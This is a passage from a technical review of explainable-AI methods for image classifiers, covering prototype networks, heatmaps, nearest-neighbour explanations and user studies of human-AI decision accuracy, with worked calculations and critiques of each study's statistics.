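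$$s_j(x) = \max_z \; \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If it is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity score of 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototypical head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototypical wing. Chen and colleagues compare this method to how ornithologists and physicians explain difficult identifications. On the bird images, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network it was built on.

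*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) describes ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each node, ProtoTree calculates $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the prototype and the nearest patch of the image. If the result is above 0.5, the prototype counts as present and the image goes right; otherwise it goes left. For example, the tree labels a bird with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye as a scarlet tanager. After pruning, the tree for the 200 species had about 200 prototypes, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000, and needed at most nine decisions to reach a label. Nauta and colleagues call the model "fully simulatable", which implies that a person could follow its decisions to the same label.

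### The agreement and distinction tasks

In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for one prediction, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and picked the correct one. With Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also picked the class they thought the classifier had predicted.

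Kim and colleagues had to simplify two of the explanations. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights, but participants saw mainly the matched pairs of image regions. The ProtoTree had 511 nodes and up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in a pilot. In the main study, all but the last two of the classifier's decisions were already filled in. For each of those two, participants judged whether a prototype was present in the image, and their answers led them to one of four species. They had practised on a simple decision tree and answered 86.5% of the questions about it correctly, so they understood the format.

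Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by class misrepresents how these models work. It does, but anyone given the scores and weights could work out the predicted class by adding up the weighted scores, without looking at the bird images. The need to simplify the explanations is also evidence against the claim that the models are interpretable as designed.

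Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants could not use their own knowledge to judge the predictions. This was a particular concern on ImageNet, where anyone can see whether a photograph shows a miniskirt. With the names hidden, a group without explanations would have had nothing to judge, so the researchers left that group out and compared the results with chance.

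The lack of a control group is reasonable for the distinction task, because people choosing among four options without explanations would be right 25% of the time. It is a serious weakness in the agreement task. People who expect computers to be right might accept most predictions whatever the screen shows, and nobody measured how often they would accept one without an explanation. A group shown sham heatmaps, like the control group in the wolf experiment, would have provided that baseline.

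Hiding the names also limits what the study can show about the decision criterion. A birdwatcher who reads "red-bellied woodpecker" can check the prediction against memory, but HIVE measures only how well people can judge correctness from an explanation without the name.

### How little acceptance tells

Participants accepted most predictions, whether correct or not. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of accepted predictions that would be correct if the classifier were right 75% of the time.

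| Explanation | Images | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted | Accepted predictions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 76% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 80% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 80% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 76% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 79% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 75% |

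For Grad-CAM on birds, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.724}{0.75 \times 0.724 + 0.25 \times 0.672} = \frac{0.543}{0.711} \approx 0.76$$

A prediction has a 75% chance of being correct before a participant sees the heatmap. That chance is 76% if the participant then accepts the prediction and 72% if they reject it, so their verdict is almost useless as a check on the classifier. ProtoPNet did best, but even with its explanations, acceptance raises the chance by only five points.

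Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. They conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions. People did trust wrong predictions that came with explanations, but without a comparison group, the data don't show that the explanations caused the trust.

### Picking one explanation out of four

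The distinction task makes it harder to agree with everything, because only one of the four options can be correct. The table gives the percentage of right answers separately for images the classifier labelled correctly and those it labelled incorrectly. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Explanation | Images | Correct class, classifier right | Correct class, classifier wrong | Classifier's output, classifier right | Classifier's output, classifier wrong |
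|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 71.2 | 26.4 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| BagNet | Birds | 45.6 | 32.0 | 50.4 | 30.0 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 54.5 | – | – | – |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 33.8 | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 51.2 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 38.4 | 26.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |

With Grad-CAM, participants identified the correct class for birds 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that explanations of correct predictions may be more coherent and convincing. A simpler reason may be that participants followed the heatmaps to the class the classifier favoured, which was the correct answer only when the classifier was right. The heatmaps evidently helped them recognise that class, since they could still identify the classifier's output 53.6% of the time when it was wrong (last column).

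Suppose again that the classifier is right 75% of the time. Participants would then pick the correct bird in 0.75 × 71.2% + 0.25 × 26.4% = 60% of cases. Someone who ignored the heatmaps and always took the classifier's label would be right 75% of the time. A real user could do this, but participants couldn't because the screen didn't show which of the four classes the classifier had predicted.

BagNet's explanations show its output, because it predicts the class with the most strongly activated heatmap. But participants identified the output for only half the birds that BagNet classified correctly and 30% of those it got wrong. Kim and colleagues infer that the heatmaps for its leading classes look similar to people. As in the experiment with artificial heatmaps of buses and trains, people can fail to identify an answer that the explanation contains.

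The ProtoTree task, on which participants scored 33.8%, directly tests the claim that people can simulate the model. They had to get two decisions right. If the two were equally hard, they got each right about 58% of the time, since 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34. At that rate, someone making all nine decisions on the longest path of the pruned tree would reach the classifier's label less than 1% of the time. The earlier decisions are unlikely to be much easier, because Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the top of the tree are sometimes less clear than those near the bottom.

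The four methods are harder to compare with one another. ProtoTree's options were species that share all but the last two decisions in the tree, so they may have looked more alike than the options for Grad-CAM. The classifiers differed too. Participants saw ProtoPNet and ProtoTree only on images the classifier had labelled correctly, so the distinction results don't show whether prototypes help people catch mistakes.

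In another version of the ImageNet studies, participants saw the object's true name. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues suspect that knowing the name led participants to favor heatmaps that neatly covered the object, although coverage scores had no clear relation to participants' choices.

### Understanding and the price of an explanation

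Participants rated their understanding of the method three times, on a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". The average was 3.7 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, then fell to 3.5 when they learned their scores (p < 0.05). Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse. Doing the task did not correct their overconfidence, which suggests that people need feedback to notice how little they have understood. Users who never learn which predictions were wrong don't get that feedback.

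Kim and colleagues then asked how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for participants to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, they wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for self-driving cars. ProtoPNet's loss of up to 3.5 points is well within these limits. However, the question was hypothetical, and the answers mainly show that people like having explanations. The same people had just struggled to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. For self-driving cars, giving up 10.9 points of accuracy for explanations like these would mean many more errors, and people would be unlikely to catch them.

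### Similarity in the network and similarity to the eye

A prototype explanation relies on people being able to see why two image regions match. Brendel and Bethge doubted this in a 2019 footnote, pointing out that two images can have similar values inside a network without sharing any feature a person would recognise. Nauta and colleagues also found that it wasn't always clear why ProtoTree rated an image as highly similar to a prototype.

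Kim and colleagues measured the gap by asking participants to rate how similar the matched regions were. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the classifier's similarity scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement task. Negative values mean agreement, presumably because the classifier's best match has rank 1. Kim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap because these correlations were not significant. But the p-values are consistent with a calculation from only ten points, one for each prototype, and with so few points even a correlation of −0.6 would not have been significant. The evidence for a gap is therefore good for ProtoTree but weak for ProtoPNet.

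Some of the gap may come from how similarity was measured. Davoodi and colleagues argue that fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people interpret the options differently, which would lower the correlation even if the similarity people saw matched what the classifier computed. They also criticise the rectangles that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree draw around a match. In one example, the network had matched the background, but the rectangle included part of the object. In their own tests, they outline only the strongly activated area and ask people to choose between two prototypes instead of rating each one. Choosing is easier, but it measures only which prototype seems better to people, not what they can do with it.

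*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem without human participants. It argues that ProtoPNet's reasoning is interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. The paper produced counterexamples of both kinds, in which the network scored different-looking patches as similar and similar-looking patches as different.

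First, the researchers took correctly classified bird photographs and searched for noise that would move a match to a senseless place. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255. In one example, the network had matched a prototypical head with the bird's head. After they added noise that people couldn't see, it matched the same prototype even more strongly with the bird's stomach, and the label was still correct. Somebody has to construct such noise deliberately, so this is evidence that such mismatches can happen, but it doesn't show how often they do.

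The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when images come from different sources. They then showed the trained network compressed and uncompressed copies of the same test photograph. The copies look almost identical to a person, but the similarity scores fell sharply for the uncompressed one. The network had learned to use traces of compression as a spurious signal, but its explanation still showed one bird's wing next to another. Like the blurred backgrounds in the arthritis and dog experiments, this signal has no separate location in the image for an explanation to highlight. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

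### Attempts to repair prototypes

In prototype classifiers, a matched pair doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced the match. ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype, so the user can look for what they have in common. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, but the user still can't tell shape from texture. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype classifiers in *This looks like what?* and still consider the problem unresolved. Of those papers, 45 propose methods and only three analyse existing ones. The reviewers add that tests with domain experts on real tasks are rare because of their high cost.

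Most studies with people test whether the prototypes make sense. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. A radiologist in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) considered about 88% of ProtoPNet's prototypes for malignant cases good, but only 50% of those for benign cases. *Tell me why* (2025), which builds its classifier on a general-purpose vision network, reports that on average 86% of a prototype's image samples belonged to one category, such as "breast" or "beak". One prototype responded to writing in the image, such as a signature, which could be a spurious signal. These studies measured different things, so their figures don't establish that prototypes have improved. *Tell me why* also doesn't establish what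 happens when a user is shown the prototypes as the reason for a particular prediction.

Tomczyk and colleagues tested whether the regions that an explanation highlights contain the evidence for a prediction. They gave several transformer-based prototype classifiers only those regions, each processed separately so that no information could come from the rest of the image. On the 200 bird species, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points for the least affected classifiers, by 40 for ProtoPNet and by 82 for ProtoViT. In their own classifier, each part or pair of parts contributes evidence calculated only from its own pixels. Its explanations predicted the effect of removing a part far better than those of the other methods, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with at most 0.34. These explanations show where the evidence comes from, but a user still has to work out what makes a part resemble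 its prototype.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) addresses that second problem by separating what a part is from how it looks. It assigns each location in an image to exactly one of 1,024 learned concepts, such as "wheel", and uses no more than 16 concepts per image. A separate code records the variant, such as the type of wheel. A simple classifier that used only this description reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for the original network. A user study supported the finding that these concepts are more consistent across images than concepts based on language. Consistency should make a prototype easier to recognise, but a prediction based on easily recognised concepts can still be wrong.

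### ProDG and prototypes from an image generator

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) creates prototypes with an image generator and needs only a trained classifier. Most earlier methods cut prototypes out of existing photographs, which is impossible when the data are confidential, as hospital images often are.

At each position in the image, the classifier has a list of activations $\Phi(x)$, and a single visual property usually affects many of them. ProDG multiplies this list by an orthogonal matrix $U$, which rotates it, to get new channels $Z = U\Phi(x)$ that should each stand for one property. It makes the opposite rotation in the classifier's last layer, so every label stays the same. The program measures how well channel $c$ isolates a property by its purity at the position $(h, w)$ where the channel is most active:

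$$\text{purity} = \frac{Z_{c,h,w}}{\lVert Z_{:,h,w}\rVert}$$

If the activations there are 4, 0 and 3, the purity of the first channel is 4/5 = 0.8. The program alternates between adjusting $U$ and adjusting the text codes that control the generator, until the generated images give each channel a high purity. To explain a prediction, it selects the channels that contributed most to the predicted class and shows generated images for each, with a box around the relevant part.

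The opposite rotation guarantees that the labels don't change. Borycki and colleagues say it guarantees faithfulness, but it doesn't guarantee that a generated picture shows what the channel responded to in the user's photograph. Feature visualization has the same weakness, since both methods show images chosen for an extreme response. The generator also has to be able to depict the subject, and Borycki and colleagues recommend a different one for specialised fields.

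In the user study, participants saw a photograph and chose between explanations based on the classes it activated most strongly and explanations based on random classes. On ImageNet, they chose correctly 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, two methods that take prototypes from existing photographs. They did worse on birds. The paper doesn't state how many people took part. The standard deviations are 0.44 for ProDG, 0.50 for EPIC and 0.15 for InfoDisent, and the last is far too small for single right-or-wrong answers. The figures therefore probably come from experiments with different formats, which makes ProDG's lead hard to interpret.

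Participants also ranked the three methods by how well each reflected the classifier's decision. ProDG had the best average rank at 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. The paper calls the gap between ProDG and InfoDisent significant, but not the much larger gap between ProDG and EPIC. Since the test applies the same threshold to every pair, the paper has probably reversed the two results.

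Choosing between likely and random classes is also much easier than the distinction task. If the photograph shows a tortoise and the random class is a truck, participants can find the answer from general resemblance alone. A classifier's mistakes usually involve classes that look alike. To test whether generated prototypes help people spot such mistakes, researchers could give participants the classifier's four most likely classes and include enough images on which its first choice is wrong.

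## Heatmaps against similar training images in joint human-AI decisions

Participants in HIVE judged predictions without seeing the class names, but people who use a classifier normally see its label and can compare it with what they already know. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested explanations under these more realistic conditions. Its participants, 320 members of the public and 11 machine-learning experts, saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and judged whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar training images. When a person and a classifier decide together, researchers call them a human-AI team and ask whether the team is right more often than the classifier alone.

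### What each group saw

The classifier was ResNet-34, which labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Half of the lay participants judged its labels for ImageNet photographs, and the other half for photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw only one kind of explanation.

One group saw only the confidence score. Another also saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. A third saw heatmaps from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image (2.5% to 20% of the pixels) that gives the class the highest score. A fourth saw heatmaps much like the control map in the wolf experiment. They came from a separate network that marks the most conspicuous object without using ResNet-34.

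The last group saw the three nearest neighbours of the photograph. To find them, a program runs the photograph $x$ and the training images of the predicted class through the network, reads off the activations $\phi$ of the last convolutional layer, and picks the three training images with the smallest distance

$$d(x, x_i) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert$$

All the neighbours come from the predicted class. If the network labels a bee-eater "lorikeet", the user sees three lorikeets and may notice that the bird in the photograph lacks their blue and orange pattern. The user can compare the neighbours with the photograph, but they don't show how the network arrived at its label.

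Before each question, every group also saw a short definition of the predicted class and three sample images of it. Even the group with only confidence scores therefore saw examples, so the experiment measures what the most similar images add to these ordinary samples.

### Accuracy on a deliberately difficult test

For each collection, Nguyen and colleagues chose 150 photographs that the network had labelled correctly and 150 that it had labelled incorrectly. They divided these by how well the network's confidence score indicated whether its label was correct. "Easy" photographs had correct labels with a confidence of at least 0.8 or wrong labels with a confidence below 0.3. "Hard" photographs were the reverse, with low confidence in correct labels or high confidence in wrong ones. "Medium" photographs had a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6. They also added 150 adversarial images, made by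 changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 255 until the network gave a wrong label.

The table gives the percentage of right decisions. The columns for all images include the adversarial ones, and the others cover only natural photographs.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet: all images | ImageNet: label correct | ImageNet: label wrong | Dogs: all images | Dogs: label correct | Dogs: label wrong |
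|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 85.62 | 60.80 | 61.71 | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 89.14 | 59.38 | 60.56 | 77.85 | 39.47 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 86.67 | 60.31 | 56.67 | 79.03 | 32.48 |
| Conspicuous object | 72.06 | 83.77 | 60.42 | 61.67 | 71.17 | 46.18 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 89.28 | 63.33 | 57.20 | 79.56 | 33.01 |

On ImageNet, people shown similar training images did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the conspicuous-object heatmap (p < 0.035). They also did 3.6 points better than people shown only confidence scores, but the paper doesn't list this difference as significant. The similar images helped people both to accept correct labels and to reject wrong ones.

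On dogs, people shown neighbours or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only confidence scores (p < 0.024). They accepted about 73% of the labels for natural photographs, compared with 67% for the confidence-only group, when only half of those labels were correct. When the network mistakes an Eskimo dog for a malamute, the nearest malamutes look very much like the dog in the photograph, so the wrong label seems right. The dog task was so hard that every group scored below the 67% or so that someone would have got by rejecting every label, since two thirds of all the images had wrong labels.

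The 11 experts judged only ImageNet photographs. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. This agrees with the result for lay participants, but the groups are too small to show that expertise makes no difference.

### Converting the results to ordinary photographs

Wrong labels and misleading confidence scores were much more common in this test than in ordinary use, which can change which explanation looks best. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of ordinary photographs. People with explanation A accept 95% of its correct labels and reject 30% of its wrong ones. People with explanation B accept 85% and reject 50%. In a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, A scores 62.5% and B scores 67.5%. On ordinary photographs, the scores are

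$$A: \; 0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 30 = 88.5, \qquad B: \; 0.9 \times 85 + 0.1 \times 50 = 81.5$$

so A is now ahead. Nguyen and colleagues made the same kind of conversion with six bins, one for each combination of difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and label (correct or wrong). They multiplied a group's accuracy in each bin by that bin's share of the original collection and added up the results, leaving out the adversarial images.

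Easy photographs with correct labels make up 70.93% of the dog photographs. People shown similar training images accepted 97.46% of these labels, while people shown only confidence scores accepted 86.67%. This difference alone gives the first group a lead of more than seven points in overall accuracy, which explains how they could do badly on the difficult test and best on ordinary dog photographs.

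The paper compares these estimates with "AI alone", the accuracy of a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence threshold (0.55 for ImageNet and 0.50 for dogs) and rejects the rest. This differs from the network's usual accuracy. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79% of the time, people with only confidence scores 84.79%, and people with the best heatmaps 88.77%. On dogs, the rule was right 81.14% of the time. People with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse, and the paper cites 76.45% for comparison. Only people with neighbours did better than the rule, at 82.88%.

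All three kinds of heatmap beat the rule on ImageNet by about 6 to 8 points, including the one that doesn't use the classifier. So some of the benefit may come from pointing out the main object, which doesn't require explaining the classifier.

The comparison with AI alone also has a flaw. The human estimates leave out photographs with a confidence of 0.3 to 0.4 or 0.6 to 0.8, about a fifth of each collection, but the figures for AI alone include them. On the photographs that the human estimates do cover, the threshold rule gets every easy one right, every hard one wrong, and, judging from the accuracies the paper lists for different thresholds, about 55% of the medium ones right. Its accuracy would then be

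$$\text{ImageNet: } 75.2 + 0.56 \times 17.3 \approx 85\%, \qquad \text{dogs: } 74.1 + 0.54 \times 20.2 \approx 85\%$$

where 75.2% and 74.1% are the shares of easy photographs, and 17.3% and 20.2% are the shares of medium ones. Against this fairer standard, people with the best heatmaps still beat the classifier on ImageNet by about four points, but people with only confidence scores merely match it. On dogs, no group beats it.

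### Localisation scores and human decisions

Developers often score a heatmap by how well it matches a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, the heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the highlighted area $H$ with the box $B$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap B|}{|H \cup B|}$$

If the heatmap covers 80 squares of a grid, the human's box covers 100 and they share 60, the intersection over union (IoU) is 60/120 = 0.5. A third measure, weakly supervised localisation, draws a box around the highlighted area and counts a hit if its IoU with the human's box is above 0.5.

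Nguyen and colleagues checked whether people made better decisions about photographs whose heatmaps scored well on IoU, the pointing game and localisation. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with the accuracy of the human-AI team was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for localisation. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both collections, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap missed the object.

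Only about two people judged each photograph with a given heatmap, so the accuracy for a single photograph is very imprecise, and low correlations were likely even if localisation matters somewhat. The analysis also covered only correct labels, so it can't show whether well-placed heatmaps help people catch mistakes. They probably don't, because a heatmap that neatly covers a dog gets a high score whether the network has named the right breed or the wrong one.

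### Whether the user can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that AI explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the user verify the AI's answer. Its main example is an AI that reports that a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the path is far easier than finding it, so a person can benefit even from an AI that makes more mistakes than people do.

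Most explanations describe what influenced the AI's answer. A film review may contain many enthusiastic phrases and still be negative overall, so highlighting those phrases shows why the AI rated the review as positive but not whether that rating is correct. An AI can also give the right answer for a bad reason, and seeing that reason may lead the user to reject the answer. Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters little for a single decision, although it may matter for finding faults in a model.

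They support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, the team did better than either the person or the AI alone, which they call complementary performance. In 21 of the others, the team did not achieve this. In the remaining three, it did, but so did teams in which people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

The dog results fit this argument well. Most lay people can't tell a malamute from an Eskimo dog, and neither a heatmap highlighting the dog's face nor three more photos of malamutes shows them what to check. Recognizing a breed's name made almost no difference when people saw only confidence scores. They were right 61.9% of the time on breeds they said they knew and 61.6% on the others.

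The ImageNet results fit the argument less well. Fok and Weld list the 2021 experiment as one in which heatmaps neither allowed verification nor produced complementary performance, yet people with heatmaps did better on ordinary ImageNet photographs than both the classifier and people with only confidence scores. The experiment can't show whether this was complementary performance, because no group classified the photographs without the AI. The argument could still hold if the users did the verifying themselves. Most people can recognise a ladle, and a heatmap may help by showing which object in a crowded kitchen the label refers to.

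That is plausible, but the argument can fit any outcome if researchers decide whether an explanation allows verification only after seeing the results. They could test the argument by first measuring how quickly and accurately people check answers with each explanation, and then predicting which teams will improve.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates how much an explanation could add to what people already know, and applies this to earlier experiments on text. Explanations improved people's decisions about deceptive texts. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained little information that people lacked, and decisions hardly improved. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that explanations improved visual inspection, including in a factory. This is compatible with the verification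 argument, since an inspector who knows where a defect is supposed to be can check there.

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, because it depends on whether the AI's output turns out to be right, which nobody can know when deciding. Following an adviser that is right 99.999% of the time isn't a mistake just because the adviser is wrong this time. They propose that people should rely on the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. By this standard, a lay person judging dog breeds should usually follow the confidence threshold, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

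### Matching parts of two photographs

Users shown whole photographs have to work out which details to compare. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) added boxes that connect matching parts and built the comparison into the classifier. The classifier finds the 50 training images most similar to the photograph and divides each image into 49 patches. It then re-ranks the 50 images by their five best-matching pairs of patches and chooses the most common class among the top 20 as the label. The user sees up to five of these images with the matched patches marked. The classifier's two versions, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, find the matching patches in different ways.

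They tested each explanation with about 60 people on ImageNet and about 60 on bird species. Half of the labels were wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Classifier and explanation | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.56 | 65.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.76 | 64.75 |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 78.87 | 67.64 |
| EMD-Corr without boxes | 77.72 | 64.12 |
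| CHM-Corr with boxes | 77.23 | 69.72 |
| CHM-Corr without boxes | 77.56 | 65.72 |

On birds, the boxes significantly improved decisions, by about four points with both methods. People with CHM-Corr rejected 53% of wrong labels, compared with 41% without explanations and 33% with nearest neighbours, but they were about four points less likely than people without explanations to accept correct labels. In line with the verification argument, the boxes gave lay people specific details to compare, although more than 30% of their decisions were still wrong.

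On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people without explanations did best. This may not contradict the 2021 result, in which neighbours helped, because each group in the new experiment judged the mistakes of a different classifier, and some mistakes may have been easier to spot than others. Comparing the same images with and without boxes is more reliable because the classifier is the same.

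The researchers also calculated how accurate teams would be if the classifier handled the photographs it was confident about and people judged the rest. This improved accuracy by about two points on average on ImageNet but made almost no difference on birds. The team without explanations was the most accurate on both, at 88.63% on ImageNet and 87.45% on birds. CHM-Corr's boxes helped people judge birds, but not enough to make up for its less accurate classifier.

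In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), users could choose the patches that CHM-Corr compares and see how the label changed. The 18 machine-learning experts in the experiment were right 73.6% of the time when they could choose the patches and 72.7% when the patches were fixed. Choosing the patches evidently didn't help them decide which label to believe.

### Neighbours from several classes

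Similar training images from the predicted class can show that a label is plausible, but not whether another label fits better. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze where the user must decide which of three exits is nearest. A path to the AI's chosen exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would. They predicted that showing all three paths would produce complementary performance.

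*PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours) shows the closest training image from each of the five most probable classes (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A user who wants to know whether a bird is a Caspian tern also sees the other terns it might be. In an experiment with 60 people, 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted species and 27 saw one from each of five species. Accuracy was 54.55% in the first group and 64.58% in the second.

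People with neighbours from several species rejected 49.31% of wrong labels, compared with 22.28% in the other group. But they accepted only 79.78% of correct labels, compared with 90.99%. The test used equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, whereas the classifier was right 88.59% of the time on the full collection. At that rate, the accuracies would be

$$0.886 \times 79.8 + 0.114 \times 49.3 \approx 76\%$$

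for people with several species and about 83% for people with only the predicted one. A person who accepted every label would be right 88.59% of the time. On these figures, showing several species would improve overall accuracy only if the classifier were right less than about 71% of the time. It could still be worthwhile for a more accurate classifier if accepting a wrong label cost more than about three times as much as rejecting a correct one. The result supports part of the maze prediction, since people caught more mistakes when they could compare alternatives, but not the prediction of complementary performance.

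The neighbours contained more information than people used. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to judge whether two photographs show the same species, and used it to compare the new photograph with one neighbour from each of the ten most probable species. Multiplying its scores by the classifier's raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%. Lay people may need practice telling birds apart before they can benefit from the same comparisons.

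Showing alternatives doesn't always help people catch mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose well above the baseline when the model was right, but showed no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Unlike with photographs of several species, people had nothing to compare because they saw only the answers.

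Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, kept all the neighbours in the predicted class but chose typical examples instead of the closest ones. When the predicted label is wrong, the closest examples are often unusual members of that class that happen to resemble the image, so typical examples make the mismatch easier to see. To find these examples, the researchers combine a class into a single image by taking the median of each pixel, then select the training images closest to it in the regions that matter most to the classifier.

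They tested this on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, with 98 English speakers. People shown typical examples judged 70% of the labels correctly and took about 13 seconds per image, compared with 65% and 16 seconds for people shown the closest examples. On a five-point scale of how correct a label seemed, the group with typical examples rated wrong labels lower (2.49 versus 2.83), while both groups rated correct labels almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). Unlike showing several species, showing typical examples therefore helped people notice errors without making them doubt correct labels. Trust in the system didn't differ significantly. But the digits were clean and centred, and an average image of a bird species photographed in many poses would be a blur. The experiment also had no group without explanations.

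### Text explanations when the user can't see the image

Someone who can't see a photograph can't compare it with similar training images. Blind people, for example, may take a photograph and ask a vision-language model about it. The model, which takes images and text and answers in words, can explain its answer, but the user can't check whether the details it mentions are there. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tried to help such users by attaching quality scores to the explanations.

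One score, visual fidelity, measures how much of the explanation matches the image. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a clock on the building?", and a vision-language model answers them by looking at the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers. The other score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer better than the alternatives. After hiding any mention of the possible answers, a program estimates the probability $p_j$ that the explanation implies each answer $j$, and calculates

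$$S_{\text{contrast}} = \frac{p_0}{\sum_j p_j}$$

where $p_0$ belongs to the model's own answer. In one example, a model said that a photograph showed noon, citing a clock and the shadows. The correct answer was afternoon. Only half of the visual details checked out, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, which gives a contrastiveness of 0.98/1.71 = 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a clear warning.

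In the user study, participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the image. They judged whether the answer was correct or said they were unsure. The study used two collections of questions, each with 30 participants per condition and equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On one collection, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over the explanation alone. The share of cases in which people believed a wrong answer fell by 15.4 points, and the share in which they disbelieved a right one fell by 5.3. Results were similar on the other collection, which consists of questions from blind and low-vision people. Random scores did not produce the same benefit, so the gain can't come simply from seeing a number.

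The scores seem to work mainly as a better confidence estimate. When He and colleagues showed the same numbers under the label "AI confidence", people did about equally well. Scores that more closely matched the true chance of a correct answer also led to better decisions. Participants could therefore use a low score without understanding what was wrong with the explanation.

The visual fidelity score also uses a second check of the image, by default from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The study didn't compare the scores with simply showing users the second model's answer, which might help just as much. Accuracy excludes cases in which participants said they were unsure, which may have been the hardest. The participants were sighted people who weren't shown the images, so we don't yet know whether the scores help blind users, who may have more experience of judging descriptions they can't check.

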